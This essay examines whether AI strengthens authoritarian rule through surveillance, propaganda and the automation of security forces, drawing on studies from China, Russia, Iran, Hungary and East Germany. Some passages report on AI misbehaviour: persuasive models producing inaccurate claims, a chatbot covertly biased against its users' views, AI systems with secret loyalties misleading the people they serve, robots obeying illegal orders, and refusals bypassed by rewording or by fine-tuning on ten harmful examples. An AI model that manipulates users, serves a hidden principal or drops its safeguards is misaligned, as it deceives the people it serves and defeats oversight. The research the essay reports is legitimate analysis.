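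Resentment is a more serious drawback, though digital surveillance may cause less of it than in-person surveillance. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) gave college students in two regions of China information about different surveillance operations. Reading about digital surveillance damaged their trust in other people less than reading about in-person surveillance did. Xu attributes this to the lack of physical intrusion into people's private lives. A street camera doesn't make people wonder which of their friends is an informer. But students who only read about surveillance may mind it less than people who were imprisoned because of it.

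### Health codes, metro cameras and the hijab

China's health codes gave officials a simple way to restrict people's movements during the pandemic. An app assigned each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could keep someone at home. Some people got red codes because of errors and had no good way to appeal. In 2022, when rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

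Anastasopoulos and Lian count this as a failure because it exposed the system as a political weapon. But the software had not made a wrong prediction. Officials knew whom they wanted to stop, and could do it without sending police. This seems more worrying than a faulty prediction, because a government needs only a list of names to do it. Depositors still gathered in the provincial capital that July, and the protest ended in violence.

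In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for officials to ban. On 7 December the government lifted most of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people revolt and then suddenly loosens it. The protests may well have hastened the change, but the economy was also suffering. The government also relaxed its control of the disease more than its control of politics, and police later detained some of the protesters.

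Russia has used surveillance more narrowly. In 2019 Moscow police used the metro's cameras to identify Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a solo protest. Since 2022 they have also stopped known activists in the metro on days when they expected protests. They already had the activists' names and photographs and used facial recognition to locate them, so they had no need to predict who might become an opponent. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Glukhin's favour in 2023, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court.

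After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its rules on covering their hair, but many women went on ignoring the rules. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution, and the government put them down with live ammunition and foreign militias. The death toll is disputed. Iran's government admitted to about 3,100 deaths, HRANA, a US-based activist group, had verified about 7,000 by February, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". Even by the official count, it was one of the deadliest crackdowns on protest in decades.

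The cameras did not prevent the uprising, and the government survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot. A government with equally good surveillance but less loyal forces might have fallen. For now, AI helps governments identify people to punish much more than it helps them carry out the punishment.

These cases probably make surveillance look weaker than it is, because protests that cameras failed to stop are much better known than protests that police prevented, for example by visiting the organiser the night before. The studies of Chinese cities are more informative because they include places where little happened.

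### Do people adapt or give up?

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect people to learn how to evade surveillance, as some protesters already have. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some activists in Russia painted their faces to confuse facial recognition software. But evasion can also make organizing harder. Someone who leaves her phone at home to avoid being tracked is harder to invite to a meeting, and a code that the police cannot understand may also confuse potential supporters.

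Small movements may not adapt well to surveillance. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) studied Ugandans protesting against the East African Crude Oil Pipeline. Other research has found activists teaching one another how to avoid surveillance, but these protesters had no shared methods and each looked after their own security. They assumed the state had significant capabilities and prepared mainly for arrest or abduction.

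Many people will keep quiet. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who weigh their wish to speak out against the likely punishment. In the model, if the government sees everything, people bold enough to accept the punishment say what they like and everyone else censors themselves completely, regardless of how strongly they disagree. The model predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China, other things being equal, because Russia's newer equipment monitors internet traffic in more depth, but nobody has yet confirmed this. There is some evidence that surveillance leads to self-censorship, since fewer people read Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics after newspapers revealed the scale of American online surveillance in June 2013.

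People also keep quiet if they merely believe the government sees everything, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call the "panopticon bluff". They think the bluff can collapse when people see the system fail. That is plausible, but a better system would fail less often, and a government with accurate facial recognition really can find someone who stood in front of a camera.

Silence can also be dangerous for rulers, because if everyone pretends to be loyal, a government may not know how unpopular it is until a crisis. AI could infer some of this discontent from private messages, but the people writing them have good reasons to hide what they think.

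### Does repression help a country's AI industry?

Beraja and colleagues partly explain why a controlled state might gain more from AI than a free one, which the selection argument did not explain well. Chinese firms that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost 49%. Much of this software was for commercial customers. A likely reason for the increase is that the contracts gave firms access to huge amounts of police data, which they could use to improve other products. Contracts with other public bodies in the same places had a smaller effect.

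This evidence falls well short of showing that repression helps a country win an AI race. Police contracts did not clearly help commercial innovation more in places with more unrest, so firms seem to benefit from working with the police whether or not there is unrest to suppress. The new software consisted of products rather than scientific breakthroughs. A country could also lead in facial recognition without leading in the general-purpose models that would be used for most economic and military work.

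### Selling surveillance abroad

Governments can buy these systems instead of developing them. Chinese firms were about three times as likely to start exporting after they won a police contract in a place with recent unrest. According to The Diplomat (2024), Chinese systems are cheap because companies make them on a large scale, and buyers know they work because China has already used them. *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) argues that the main danger is that AI will let authoritarian governments suppress any protest. Iran's experience so far suggests that this claim is too strong.

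Buying surveillance equipment doesn't reproduce China's whole system. The political scientist Minxin Pei told China Books Review (2024) that the Communist Party learned from the 1989 Tiananmen protests that it should stop opponents early, and spent the next thirty years getting better at it. The Diplomat attributes China's strength to combining technology with a party organisation that other autocracies lack. A government that buys cameras still needs honest officials to review the alerts and police who respond when ordered.

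AI may make that organisation less important. Anyone can download capable Chinese models such as Qwen, and a small ministry could use one to read the reports and messages that once occupied thousands of officials. But AI would be much less help when police fail to turn up.

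## How much does AI strengthen propaganda and persuasion?

A government that can't rely on its police has good reason to make people want to obey. Cameras can show who organised a protest, but a ruler whom most people think competent will face fewer protests. In experiments, AI now changes minds more effectively than expert human persuaders. It has had much less effect on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes.

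### Why rulers might prefer manipulation to force

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many modern autocrats survive by convincing people that they govern well, whereas Stalin and Mao relied on terror. In the paper's model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent. Ordinary people can't observe this directly, but a small, well-informed elite can. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it revolts. To prevent this, an incompetent ruler can bribe the elite to keep quiet, censor them, or broadcast propaganda that blames hard times on outside events. All of these cost money that could have raised living standards. Open violence would backfire by damaging the ruler's image of competence.

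Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* shows that incompetent dictators can stay in power as long as economic shocks are not too large, and that their reputations may even improve while living standards fall.

Guriev and Treisman also collected data on post-1945 autocrats who lasted at least five years. Of those who took power in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. In Gallup surveys from authoritarian countries, graduates approved of their leaders less than other people did and were more aware of censorship. Guriev and Treisman think this is because graduates see their rulers' failings more clearly. But graduates might want more freedom, whatever they think of the ruler's competence.

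The theory has important exceptions. Guriev and Treisman accept in a later book, reviewed by LSE (2023), that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia still rule largely by fear. Treisman acknowledged in an article in the Macau Daily Times that rulers who rely on spin may return to force in a crisis. Guriev wrote in Project Syndicate that Putin did so after his invasion of Ukraine went wrong in 2022. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, Russian cases under explicitly political laws rose by about 70% in the first half of 2025. Guriev and Treisman's figures on killings stop in 2015, and repression may have increased since. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* found that torture of political opponents was getting substantially worse in 33 countries.

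Manipulation therefore looks more like an easy first choice than a replacement for force. AI could help or hinder it. In Guriev and Treisman's model, manipulation fails when too many people are well informed or when the state can't control the media. An independent chatbot could give ordinary people some of the knowledge that used to belong to the elite, for example by explaining the government's accounts to anyone who asked. But a chatbot that followed the government's instructions could help keep them ignorant.

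### Radio and paid comments

Propaganda had uneven effects long before AI. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that between 1930 and 1933, when political news on the radio was hostile to the Nazis, the party won fewer votes where more people could listen. It also found that this disadvantage disappeared within a month after the Nazis took control of the radio.

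Radio later helped the Nazis recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. It was most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been high, and it backfired where anti-Semitism had been low. A broadcast reaches people who will hate the message as well as people who will welcome it, and AI might avoid some of this backlash by choosing who receives which message.

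The Chinese government mostly avoids arguing with its critics online. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied the "50c party", people who post on the government's behalf while posing as ordinary citizens. These people changed the subject or cheered for China and the Communist Party's revolutionary history, although most journalists and activists had thought they argued for the government's side. Privacy International's *Chinese government social media programme seeks to distract the public* gives the researchers' estimate of up to 448 million fabricated comments a year. The estimate is rough because it is extrapolated from the leaked emails of a single district's propaganda office.

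AI could write all 448 million of these comments for about $63,000 a year. This assumes that a model reads 1,000 tokens of discussion before each comment and then writes 100, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. People writing one comment a minute would need about 7.5 million hours, equivalent to roughly 3,700 full-time jobs.

For a government as large as China's, that isn't much of a saving. A greater advantage of AI is that each fake citizen could hold a long conversation with a real one. But the 50c party's methods suggest the government doesn't want most of those conversations, since an argument draws attention to the subject.

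### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 responses from adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. They moved about 9.4 points further towards that side than a control group did. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message written by the same model.

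People's choices between well-known candidates were harder to change. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and they published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump. These effects were about four times as large as those of campaign advertisements in earlier elections.

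Scientific American reports that roughly 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles also took part, and the effects were larger among them. David Rand, a senior author, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in ten participants in those two countries changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He added that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

By 2026 AI could beat expert persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When the researchers gave people £1 and let them donate some of it to Save the Children, AI raised more money than canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years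 fundraising for the charity.

A government might care more about what people do than what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a model that makes people agree with a government won't necessarily make them do what the government wants.

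Most of the change in people's attitudes also fades.

| Conversation | Effect at first | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| AI on British policies, 2025 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after one month, for GPT-4o |
| AI on the US presidential candidates | 2.3 to 3.9 points | About a third after one month |
| AI in the contest with experts | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| People in the same contest | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero |

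These results come from one or a few conversations. Nobody knows whether repeating them would keep the effect going or bore people.

### Why facts persuade, even when they are wrong

AI seems to win mainly because it can make more claims in less time. In the contest with experts, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

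Facts also mattered most in the earlier British experiments. A model was 27% more persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence than when instructed only to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values made it less persuasive.

Telling GPT-4o to use facts also reduced the share of its claims that were accurate, from 78% with other instructions to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

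A model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one told to use real information, so lying wasn't what made the models persuasive. The false claims more likely arose because models make more mistakes when pushed to produce more claims. People were bad at noticing them: in the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought that persuader had lied.

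A government could therefore deceive its citizens unintentionally, by rewarding a model for persuading people without checking whether the model's claims are true. It also wouldn't need the best model to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They did this by training a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, then using the reply it picked.

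### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The people in these experiments were paid to discuss politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

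Eight weeks of this moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved a comparison group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote, the first effect would be a shift of about 1 percentage point and the second a shift of about 21.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics. Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimated that the argument moved people who did receive it by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Most mentions were brief. People also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

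An authoritarian government could remove some of these obstacles. If every chatbot in the country had the same bias, dissatisfied users couldn't switch to one without it. The government could also make openly persuasive conversations compulsory. The Chinese app Xuexi Qiangguo, which appeared in 2019, gives people points for reading about Xi Jinping's ideas and taking quizzes on them, and many party members have had to earn a minimum number. A chatbot version could ask users why they disagreed and keep arguing until they said they agreed. But people who fear the consequences may just pretend to agree, as they already do under surveillance.

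### Fake people and personal messages

Some governments and ruling parties have already used AI-generated people and scenes on their own citizens. In 2023 Venezuelan state television showed clips from a supposed American news channel whose English-speaking presenters were AI avatars. The avatars said that reports of the country's economic ruin were exaggerated. Viewers who believed the presenters were real foreign journalists would have given the claim more weight than if a minister had made it.

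Personalising messages has made AI only slightly more persuasive in experiments, despite a lot of concern about it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models details such as people's age, political party and reasons for their views. This made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

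Personal data may help a government more with reaching people than with choosing arguments. In 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that the Hungarian government had sent political messages to email addresses people gave when registering for a Covid vaccine, which required no sophisticated AI. The field experiment in America showed that the main difficulty is often getting people to see a political argument.

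### Chatbots that follow the state's rules

China regulates chatbots' output more directly. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power. A February 2024 technical document set out how companies should test for this. Each company needed at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse to answer, and at least 500 on subjects including China's political system and history that it should not refuse. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. A company therefore can't block everything political, and on many subjects its model has to give an answer that officials will accept.

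Chinese models behave differently from American ones on political questions. In January 2025 the software company Promptfoo gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. R1 refused about 85% of them, though simple rewording often avoided the refusals. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu later compared Chinese and American models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter answers, even in English.

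A chatbot's refusal to answer shows people that there is something to hide. Guriev and Treisman cite research on the Chinese internet in which people looked for ways round the block when a website was blocked outright, but not when it was made slow or hard to find. A chatbot would achieve something similar to the second method by giving a long, otherwise helpful answer that leaves out the important fact. The American field experiment didn't test this kind of omission. Its chatbot could add an argument only when the conversation provided an opening, whereas omission affects exactly those people who were curious enough to ask.

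State media can also influence chatbots through their training text. In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts found that language software trained on Baidu's censored encyclopedia associated democracy more closely with chaos, while software trained on Chinese Wikipedia associated it more closely with stability. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight and colleagues found text from Chinese state media in a large public training set. Training a model on more of this text made its answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable. Commercial chatbots also gave more favourable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

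State propaganda can end up in a chatbot's training data without anyone planning it, because state media are free and plentiful, while independent newspapers may charge readers or have closed. A government's propaganda could therefore affect its citizens even when they use a foreign chatbot. It could also mislead the government itself, if officials consult models trained on their own press releases. Guriev thinks dictators are already prone to mistakes such as the invasion of Ukraine because they hear so little criticism.

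### Propaganda with and without an opposition

In Hungary's April 2026 election, a government with a powerful propaganda machine faced opponents who could still speak out. Guriev and Treisman had classed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán as an informational autocrat. Shortly before the vote, *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief from EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, said state-sponsored disinformation dominated the campaign. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory reports that at least 90% of the disinformation came from inside the country, mostly from Orbán's party, Fidesz. The party also relied heavily on emotional AI-generated images and videos, according to EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 election*.

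Fidesz lost badly. CEPS's *Orbán's out, Magyar's in* (2026) reported a projected 138 of the 199 seats for Péter Magyar's Tisza party and 55 for Fidesz. Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* found that on some platforms Fidesz published two to three times as much as Tisza. But Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts drew 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's.

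Fidesz had tried to make the election about a foreign threat, saying that Ukraine and its Western allies wanted to draw Hungary into the war. But 62% of Hungarians rejected this claim, and the share who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. People may not believe a government that exaggerates a foreign threat to justify harsh measures. Still, one defeat doesn't show that the propaganda was useless, because Fidesz might have lost by more without it and had won the previous four elections with similar methods.

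Orbán could not silence Magyar, and this probably matters more than the quality of anyone's AI. In most of the experiments, people heard only one side. Suppose a government's chatbot can move voters by 10 points and the opposition's can move them back by 8. The government gains 2 points from having the better chatbot. If it bans the opposition's, it gains another 8. The Nazis benefited in much the same way when they took over a radio service that had been hostile to them.

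People may discount what they hear if they know that only one side can speak. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of mistaken beliefs about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. In other research, labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. A state would therefore gain more by hiding its own role than by hiding the AI's, and it might do best with a popular private chatbot that quietly followed official rules.

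Even a trusted chatbot would have trouble hiding mass unemployment. In Guriev and Treisman's theory, a large enough economic shock brings down a ruler who depends on spin, because people judge the government partly by how they live. A government that left most people poor after they lost their jobs to AI would probably have to fall back on force. If it instead shared the income from AI generously, it would need far less propaganda, and much of what its chatbots said about rising living standards would be true.

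## Which limits on state power would survive automation?

A ruler who uses force needs people to carry it out, and they have sometimes refused. Rulers have also had to contend with strikes, mass protests, skilled people emigrating, and their own ignorance of what was happening in the country. All these limits have depended at least partly on human work. Elections depend on it less, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone's, but someone still has to remove a losing president who refuses to leave.

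### Soldiers and police who refuse

On 9 October 1989 East Germany's government was ready to crush a demonstration in Leipzig. The day before, the party leader, Erich Honecker, had told officials to prevent any further unrest. The police assembled a force of about 8,000, including soldiers, Stasi units and part-time militiamen from the factories. They planned to split up any march, surround the smaller groups and arrest the ringleaders. Officials openly threatened to use guns, but more than 70,000 people marched.

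The historian Hertle writes in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* that the unexpected size of the crowd broke the security forces' will to act. At 6.35 p.m. Leipzig's police chief got the interior minister's permission to protect his own men instead of attacking. A local party official phoned Egon Krenz, a senior figure in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had already passed the station.

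The police chief never had to find out whether his men would shoot, but he had reasons to doubt that they would. About half of the militiamen he had counted on had stayed at home or changed sides. Activists had also handed out 30,000 leaflets asking demonstrators and police to avoid violence, according to *October 9, 1989*, a page by Leipzig's Stasi museum, the Runde Ecke. Honecker resigned on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November.

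Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded China's elite 38th Group Army, had refused more openly that May, with much less effect. On 18 May his superiors ordered him to send 15,000 troops and at least 200 armoured vehicles into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) is a transcript of his court-martial. Xu told the court he had objected that the problem needed a political solution, and that soldiers could not carry out the task when good and bad people were mixed together. He thought his army should obey the order but was unwilling to take part himself.

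*Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a leaked recording of the trial. Xu passed on the order by telephone, and the following day his fellow officers persuaded him to lead the troops after all. They did not know that the leadership had already dismissed him. The 38th Group Army set out without Xu, who later went to prison. On 20 May crowds of residents stopped the troops from reaching the centre. On the night of 3 June the army forced its way in, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people, perhaps thousands.

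Xu argued in his defence that the soldiers would have enforced martial law whoever commanded them, and he was right. China's leaders brought in as many as 300,000 troops from across the country, so they could easily do without one general. Refusal works when many people refuse at once, or when the person refusing speaks for the whole army.

*Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, Reuters, 2024) reported that in August 2024 the army chief and his generals decided their troops would not fire on civilians. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the next day. In October 2025 an elite unit in Madagascar told other soldiers to refuse to shoot, and the president reportedly fled, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025). In Iran three months later, refusals were too rare to stop the crackdown. UN News (2026) described credible reports that security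 forces had been ordered to crack down "without restraint".

Rulers can't easily tell in advance which of these outcomes they will get. That uncertainty probably restrains them more often than refusal itself does.

### Would robots refuse?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that automated security forces could remove this check. A ruler has to win and keep soldiers' loyalty, but engineers could build machines that obey one person from the start. The report is mainly about small groups seizing power illegally, but the same machines would help a government already in office put down protests. The government would not have to automate all its forces, since past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

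In one of Forethought's scenarios, rising tension with a foreign rival leads a military to hurriedly buy robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. This is one of the more convincing ways in which rivalry could lead to coercion, because competition removes soldiers who might refuse illegal orders before anyone needs to plan or want a dictatorship.

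Soldiers' refusal to obey could become a weaker limit on state power well before robots replace every soldier. If 400 operators, each directing a group of machines, could have done the job of the 8,000 men in Leipzig, Honecker could have used only the most loyal 5%. The operators might also have been hundreds of miles away, leaving protesters facing machines they could not persuade. Outside Beijing on 20 May, by contrast, residents surrounded the soldiers, talked to them and brought them food and water, and some of the troops lost the will to go on.

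If half of a human force refuses to turn out, the other half can still fight. But 8,000 robots running the same model would probably all obey an order or all refuse it, depending on how a few engineers had trained that model. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and letting no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. This would restore some of the variety found in a human army.

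All of this assumes robots much better than today's. If they arrived, cost would not be an obstacle for long. Forethought cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1. Keeping 8,000 of them on duty all year would cost about $1.3 billion at $18 an hour, but only about $70 million at $1, which even a poor dictatorship could afford.

### What protest can do without strikes

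The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan argued in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that unarmed movements succeed more often than armed ones. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the analysis to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a leader or win independence. Of those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Chenoweth counted a campaign as successful if it brought about its goal within a year of its peak.

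Chenoweth's explanation is that peaceful movements attract more people and a wider mix of people. As a movement grows, more soldiers, officials and business owners have friends or customers in it, and some of them stop cooperating with the government. In Sudan in 2019, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating, and Omar al-Bashir fell after thirty years in power.

Bahrain's monarchy crushed a large protest movement in 2011. Many of its police were Sunni Muslims recruited from abroad, while most of the protesters were Shia citizens, so few of the police had relatives in the crowd. Saudi Arabia also sent troops to support the monarchy. Bahrain probably comes closest to showing how protest would fare against forces that feel nothing for the protesters.

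Protest has become less effective. In the 1990s, 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but fewer than 34% have done so since 2010. Armed campaigns did even worse, at 8%. About 90% of movements that demanded democracy have failed since 2010, according to *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a Harvard Ash Center page about Chenoweth's research group.

Governments may have learned how to respond to protests, for instance by planting agents who provoke protesters into violence. They have also become better at keeping security forces from defecting, according to Peace Science Digest's summary of earlier work by Chenoweth. But Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. More than half of the recent movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Social media made it easy to gather a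 crowd quickly, but many movements then had no organisation that could plan the next step or negotiate.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data behind the 2011 book and found that some results were misreported and others changed under small, reasonable adjustments to the statistics. They conclude that the data do not clearly show that peaceful campaigns do much better than violent ones, though they found no evidence that peaceful campaigns backfire.

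The dataset may also be missing some campaigns, a possibility that *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) examines. The newspapers that researchers rely on may never have reported a peaceful movement that police broke up in its first week. If a list of 100 peaceful campaigns with 51 successes left out 50 such failures, the true success rate would be 34%.

If AI replaces human labour, how peaceful protest works matters more than how it compares with armed revolt. Chenoweth thinks movements rely too much on marches and should make more use of strikes. In February 2020 Hong Kong's hospital workers went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and it soon closed all but three of the crossings. AI would weaken this kind of pressure. If soldiers can't defect and a strike stops nothing, a crowd can still block a road and show how many people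 are angry. That may be enough if an election is coming, but a ruler who doesn't face one could wait for the crowd to go home.

### What planners cannot see

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge required is scattered among millions of people. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living from knowing which cargo ships have empty space. A ship would have left before a ministry learned that it had room. Prices solve the problem without anyone collecting the facts, since a shortage of tin raises its price and people use less of it, whether or not they know why.

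James C. Scott made a related argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials can tax, conscript or resettle only the people they can find and count, so states gave their subjects fixed surnames and mapped their fields. But maps leave out most of what a farmer knows. Between 1973 and 1976 Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often by force and sometimes far from good soil. It never got the productive modern farms it wanted. Harvests fell, partly because of drought, and the government had to import food.

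A state's ignorance is a poor safeguard against coercion, and it can make coercion deadlier. Tanzania's planners moved five million people before their plan failed. During the Great Leap Forward, exaggerated harvest reports helped the Chinese state keep taking grain from people who were starving. Ignorance protects people better when the government can't find them, as it did for Americans who never registered for the draft in 1917.

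AI could supply much of the knowledge that Hayek thought planners would always lack. Today, the knowledge of which corner of a field floods is mostly in the farmer's head. If robots worked the field, it would be in their records, and a ministry could read them. Automation would thus give the state access to much practical knowledge that people can now withhold. It would reveal less about what people want, because they often don't know until they see the choices and the prices.

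Officials would still have reasons to lie. The economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with satellite measurements of growth in their night-time lights, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies exaggerate growth by about 35%. Machines can expose false reports in this way because a governor can't easily fake the lights of a whole province. But people can cheat sensors too, as in 2016, when environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to make the air look cleaner. Replacing such officials with AI would not necessarily solve the problem, because a system rewarded for good harvest figures has the same incentive to inflate them as a governor rewarded for them. Forethought also warns that an AI system with a secret loyalty to someone else could give misleading advice to the people it officially serves.

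Citizens' opinions would still be harder to discover than harvests, because surveillance itself teaches people to keep quiet.

### Leaving the country

Nearly three million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled. A government that loses its doctors and engineers has a reason to treat them better, but also a reason to lock them in. East Germany responded to this pressure with more coercion, building the Berlin Wall in August 1961.

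The pressure returned in 1989. BBC's *East Germany 1989* describes how thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary and Czechoslovakia from August onwards. According to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*, the exodus led more and more people to protest openly at home, and up to 20,000 marched in Leipzig a week before the decisive demonstration. The departures could have quieted the country instead, since many of the most discontented had gone.

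Emigration from Venezuela has had less effect on its rulers. Nearly eight million people have left since 2014, including many doctors and oil engineers, and the economy suffered badly, but their departure did not bring down the government. Emigration removed many potential protesters, and some of those who left sent home money that helped their families get by.

If AI did the skilled work, citizens' threats to leave would lose most of their force. A government loses $50,000 a year when an engineer who pays that much in tax leaves, but saves $20,000 a year when someone who lives on a state payment of that size leaves. With AI doing the skilled work, it would not need a Berlin Wall to keep most people in and might pay them to go, much as Highland landlords did once they no longer needed kelp workers. It might still guard its borders closely to keep in the few people who could help a rival,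 such as AI researchers.

People could still protect themselves by emigrating if another country let them in. Rich countries now admit many immigrants because they need workers. If AI replaced workers, each new arrival would be one more person to support, and countries might become much less welcoming just as more people wanted to move.

Owners of capital would keep more of their leverage than workers would. The owner of a data centre can't move it, but can build the next one abroad and copy a trained AI model to another country in hours. This gives owners leverage over any government that does not own the AI it uses.

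### AI that refuses illegal orders

If machines replace soldiers who might refuse orders, engineers could try to design the machines to refuse too. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents refuse to break the law, whoever gives the order. They think this is especially important for agents that work for governments, because those agents could otherwise become "AI henchmen". Forethought recommends similar rules, along with outside testing and audits to look for secret loyalties.

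Some companies have already written rules of this kind. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, notes that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such power grabs, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

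In principle, machines could refuse orders more reliably than people. Xu risked prison and lost his career by refusing, but an AI system has no career to lose or family for the police to threaten. China's rules for chatbots show that companies can train models to refuse consistently, though those refusals protect the government. No AI system has yet faced an order like the one Xu refused.

The experimental evidence is discouraging. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that when people asked for help with cheating, AI models complied far more often than human helpers did. Refusal training can also be easy to undo. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

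A state could also avoid other people's rules by training its own models. Forethought cites a forecast that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by early 2027, which is a small part of a major power's military budget. Smaller states can download a capable model and retrain it. For a dictatorship, this objection seems decisive, because an AI system that obeys the law will obey a ruler who writes the laws and appoints the engineers.

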